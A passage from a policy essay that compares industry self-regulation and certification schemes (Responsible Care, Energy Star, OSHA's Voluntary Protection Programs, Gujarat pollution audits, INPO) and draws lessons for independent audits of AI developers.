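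Members were dirtier than similar companies to begin with. They were also larger, better known and more often in dirty parts of the industry. After the programme began, members reduced their pollution no faster than non-members, and in some calculations they reduced it more slowly. King and Lenox are cautious about the slower reduction because it disappears when they control for fixed differences between companies. Members might have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully.

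Self-selection may explain less here than it does for TRUSTe. The programme was compulsory for members of the association, so many of the first participants had probably joined the association for other reasons. King and Lenox also found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join later or that clean ones left. The more obvious weakness is how little the programme required. Under the pollution code, companies had to keep reducing waste but not by any set amount, so a company could arguably comply by using less office paper. The association, whose approach one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had never expelled a company for falling short.

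Emissions across the industry still fell by nearly half over the period. A chemical company could therefore have truthfully said that it joined Responsible Care and then greatly cut its pollution. Only the comparison with non-members shows that the programme probably contributed little to the reduction. AI developers will be able to make similar claims about their audits, and outsiders will struggle to test them because nobody publishes a yearly count of each developer's safeguard failures.

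The industry later tightened the rules. By 2002, it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). By King's own account in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, his research with Lenox helped bring about the improvement. Outside verification should make it harder for a company to adopt the programme only on paper. But King and Lenox's data end in 1996, so their study can't show whether members began to cut pollution faster than other companies after the changes.

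### How little some certificates check

Energy Star is a voluntary American label for energy-efficient products. Shoppers rely on it, and federal agencies generally have to buy products that carry it or a similar government designation. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates government programmes for Congress, set up four fake manufacturers and sought the label for 20 products that didn't exist.

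GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports that 15 fake products submitted by GAO under the names of fake companies received Energy Star certification. One was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. The programme approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes, and an air cleaner whose picture on the company's website showed a space heater with a feather duster stuck to it. Officials questioned a dehumidifier's remarkable efficiency figure, but approved the product after the fake company confirmed the figure by email.

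Only 4 of the 20 products were in categories that required any independent verification. Officials rejected two of these, a light bulb and a fan. GAO had claimed that a designated laboratory had tested the fan, but officials asked the laboratory and learned that this was false. They accepted the company's word that the third product, the air cleaner, met a safety standard, and GAO never got an answer about the fourth. Of the 16 products that needed no independent check, 14 got the label and GAO got no answer about the other two.

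To catch these frauds, the programme only needed someone to contact the laboratory. AI auditors have a similarly routine job in confirming that the model they tested is the one customers use.

GAO's test shows that cheating was easy but not that it was common. Real manufacturers have reputations to lose, and competitors sometimes test one another's products. GAO also didn't examine the checks made after products went on sale. A covert test like this would be hard to run on AI developers, because a website and a rented mailbox wouldn't make a fake frontier AI company convincing. It would be easier to test the auditors, for example by giving them a model with a planted fault, as in the auditing games.

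The Department of Energy (2013) dates the reforms to 2010, when its first programme of laboratory tests began, and 2011, when third-party certification became a requirement. Under the Environmental Protection Agency's *Third-Party Certification* rules, a laboratory recognised by the agency must now test every product, and a recognised certification body must review it, before the product can carry the label.

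Certification bodies must also retest at least 10% of certified basic models once they are on sale, according to *ENERGY STAR Testing and Verification*. The EPA can nominate up to half of the products for these tests, and the certification bodies pick the rest at random. This mixture is sensible because officials can follow up suspicions and no manufacturer can be sure of avoiding a test. A manufacturer can dispute a failed test, but if it loses, the EPA removes the product from the programme and lists it publicly, according to EPA's *Verification Testing*.

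A product that stays on the market for three years, with a 10% chance of being retested each year, has a 27% chance of being retested at least once. Under the deterrence formula for inspections, that would discourage a false claim if the manufacturer expected to gain less than about 37% of what it would lose by getting caught. AI evaluators mostly test models before release, so developers have little reason to worry about a similar test later.

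The second scheme that GAO examined gives employers a stronger incentive to join, because it can reduce the scrutiny they face. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator, runs the Voluntary Protection Programs for worksites with exemplary safety systems. OSHA stops routine inspections of sites that qualify, but still inspects them after deaths, serious injuries or complaints.

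The entry check is fairly serious. Three to five OSHA staff spend about four days at the site, interviewing employees and verifying injury rates, sometimes with help from volunteers who work at other member sites. But sites in the top category then go three to five years without another review, and OSHA relies heavily on their own reports in the meantime.

In *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), GAO looked at all 30 member sites where workers had died between January 2003 and August 2008. Five sites left voluntarily, OSHA put five on probation for a year, and three were still awaiting the results of investigations. The other 17 stayed in the program until their next scheduled review. One of them had three fatal accidents in that period. Another kept its top rating after OSHA found seven serious violations connected with a death.

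GAO also found that 12% of sites had an average injury or illness rate above that of their industry, although membership required low rates. The self-reported rates differed from what OSHA found on site in 35% of the sampled cases with available data. Some employees told GAO that managers used the requirement for low rates to pressure workers not to report injuries. An AI developer that had to show few safeguard failures to keep a certificate might similarly find ways to record fewer.

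OSHA defended the programme by pointing out that members reported injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. This is weak evidence, even if the figures are right, because sites needed low rates to get in. GAO noted that OSHA had never compared members with similar sites outside the programme. GAO's findings show that membership was poor evidence of a site's current safety. They don't show that the programme made workplaces more dangerous, since the thirty sites with deaths were a small share of the more than 2,000 in the programme, and a fatal accident can happen at a well-run site.

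The programme was also growing fast, from 1,039 sites in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008. OSHA's head office gave its regional offices targets for signing up new sites, so they had little reason to remove existing ones. Governments that want to announce that many AI developers have signed up to audits could be similarly reluctant to remove any.

In August 2009, OSHA's acting head responded with a memorandum, *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs* (Barab, 2009), ordering regional offices to make changes. Four years later, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) concluded that OSHA's controls were still insufficient. It found that 13% of participants had injury rates above their industry's average or citations for safety violations. The office also compared a sample of reported injury rates with the original records, and 60%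 of the rates were off by more than half, according to ISHN's *OSHA doesn't have sufficient control over VPP program*. The sample was chosen by judgement, so the 60% figure can't be generalised to the whole programme. OSHA replied that most sites had exemplary safety systems.

Energy Star's reform seems more robust than OSHA's because it moved the check to laboratories, while OSHA mainly told the same offices to apply their rules better. But a refrigerator is also much easier to test than a workplace, and an AI company is more like a workplace in this respect.

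In September 2012, a fire killed more than 250 people at a garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, that had received a certificate for good working conditions, including safety, only weeks before. Locked exits and barred windows trapped many of the victims. One disaster can't show how often such certificates are wrong, but an outdated audit is an unlikely explanation for this one. A manager can unlock a door for an announced visit and lock it again afterwards, so even a recent certificate may be weak evidence of conditions on an ordinary day.

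### Nuclear operators that review one another

American nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Its teams, which include staff from other companies, visit each plant and write a confidential review. The reviewers are not independent in the usual sense, since they work for or with the industry they judge. INPO therefore appears to fall short of the standards in the evaluators' open letter.

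Yet it has a good reputation. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied it in detail and concluded that it was highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. They also discuss why it might have succeeded where Responsible Care did not.

One reason is that INPO had a powerful regulator behind it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", could close a plant. According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice chosen to show the commission its assessment of a plant. Each time, the commission then inspected the plant itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. Two referrals were enough because plant managers only had to know that INPO was willing to make them. Insurers added to the pressure because they could charge a badly rated plant more.

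Other operators also had good reason to care, because a serious accident at one plant could have led the government to close them all, or at least to impose expensive new rules. Chemical companies had a shared reputation to protect as well, but King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect a reputation by working on public perception instead of the underlying problem. This is harder if a regulator's own inspectors can see the problem.

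Nuclear operators were few, and government regulation limited competition between them. They could share lessons and let a competitor's engineers see how they ran a plant without losing much business.

The evidence for INPO's success has limits. Every American nuclear operator belongs to it, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did for chemicals. The commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, which makes it hard to separate INPO's effect from the regulator's. Serious accidents are so rare that their absence proves little. If each of 100 reactors had a 1 in 2,000 chance of a serious accident every year, there would still be a 37% chance of having none in 20 years. Measures such as how often plants shut down unexpectedly are more informative, but stricter regulation could have improved those too.

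AI developers resemble nuclear operators in that there are only a few leading ones and a disaster at one would hurt the others. But they compete fiercely, and Anthropic gave competition as a reason for withholding METR's evidence even from a parliamentary committee. Developers would be very reluctant to let a rival's engineers inspect their training runs. Antitrust law can also restrict the penalties that competitors agree to impose on one another.

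### What separates the stronger schemes

The table compares whether anyone checked each scheme's evidence independently of the company, and who could act on a bad result.

| Scheme | Independent check | Who could act on a bad result | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, ordinary audits | Weak; the plant chose and paid the auditor | Regulator | 29% of audits falsely reported a pass |
| Gujarat, reformed audits | Assigned auditor; unannounced repeats of 20% of readings | Regulator | About 6% did so; pollution fell |
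| Responsible Care, 1990s | None required | Trade association, which had expelled nobody | Members improved no faster than others |
| Energy Star before reform | None for most products | Programme officials | 15 of 20 fake products got the label |
| Voluntary Protection Programs | On-site review, usually every 3 to 5 years | OSHA, which often left sites in | 12% of sites above their industry's injury rate |
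| INPO | Reviewers from the industry; separate inspections by the regulator | Regulator, insurers, other operators | Good reputation, but no comparison group |

Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and it punished plants when it had evidence of violations. But officials thought the audits were so unreliable that they barely looked at them. Plants had a reason to clean up once auditors had an incentive to report truthfully, even though the legal penalties hadn't changed.

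A good check also needs to have consequences when the result is bad. After workers died at 30 of the model sites in its programme, OSHA needed a rule requiring someone to decide, on the record, whether each site should stay. It didn't need better auditors to discover the deaths, because it had already investigated most of them.

INPO is a partial exception to the idea that good auditors must be independent. Its reviewers came from the industry, but they had their own reasons to want problems fixed, and the regulator could check the plants separately. A consulting firm that earns money from an AI developer and wouldn't suffer from the developer's accidents has neither that incentive nor a regulator making separate checks. INPO's record therefore adds little credibility to Accenture's work for Anthropic.

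INPO's example also complicates the case for publication. Its reviews were confidential, which probably made plant staff more candid, and they still seem to have led to improvements because people with power over the plant could learn the results. Transluce's work at OpenAI is similar in that the company's oversight committee will get the findings that the public won't. But that committee is part of OpenAI's own foundation, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a government agency and could send in its own inspectors. INPO's record would better support a confidential AI audit if a regulator could read the full report and check it.
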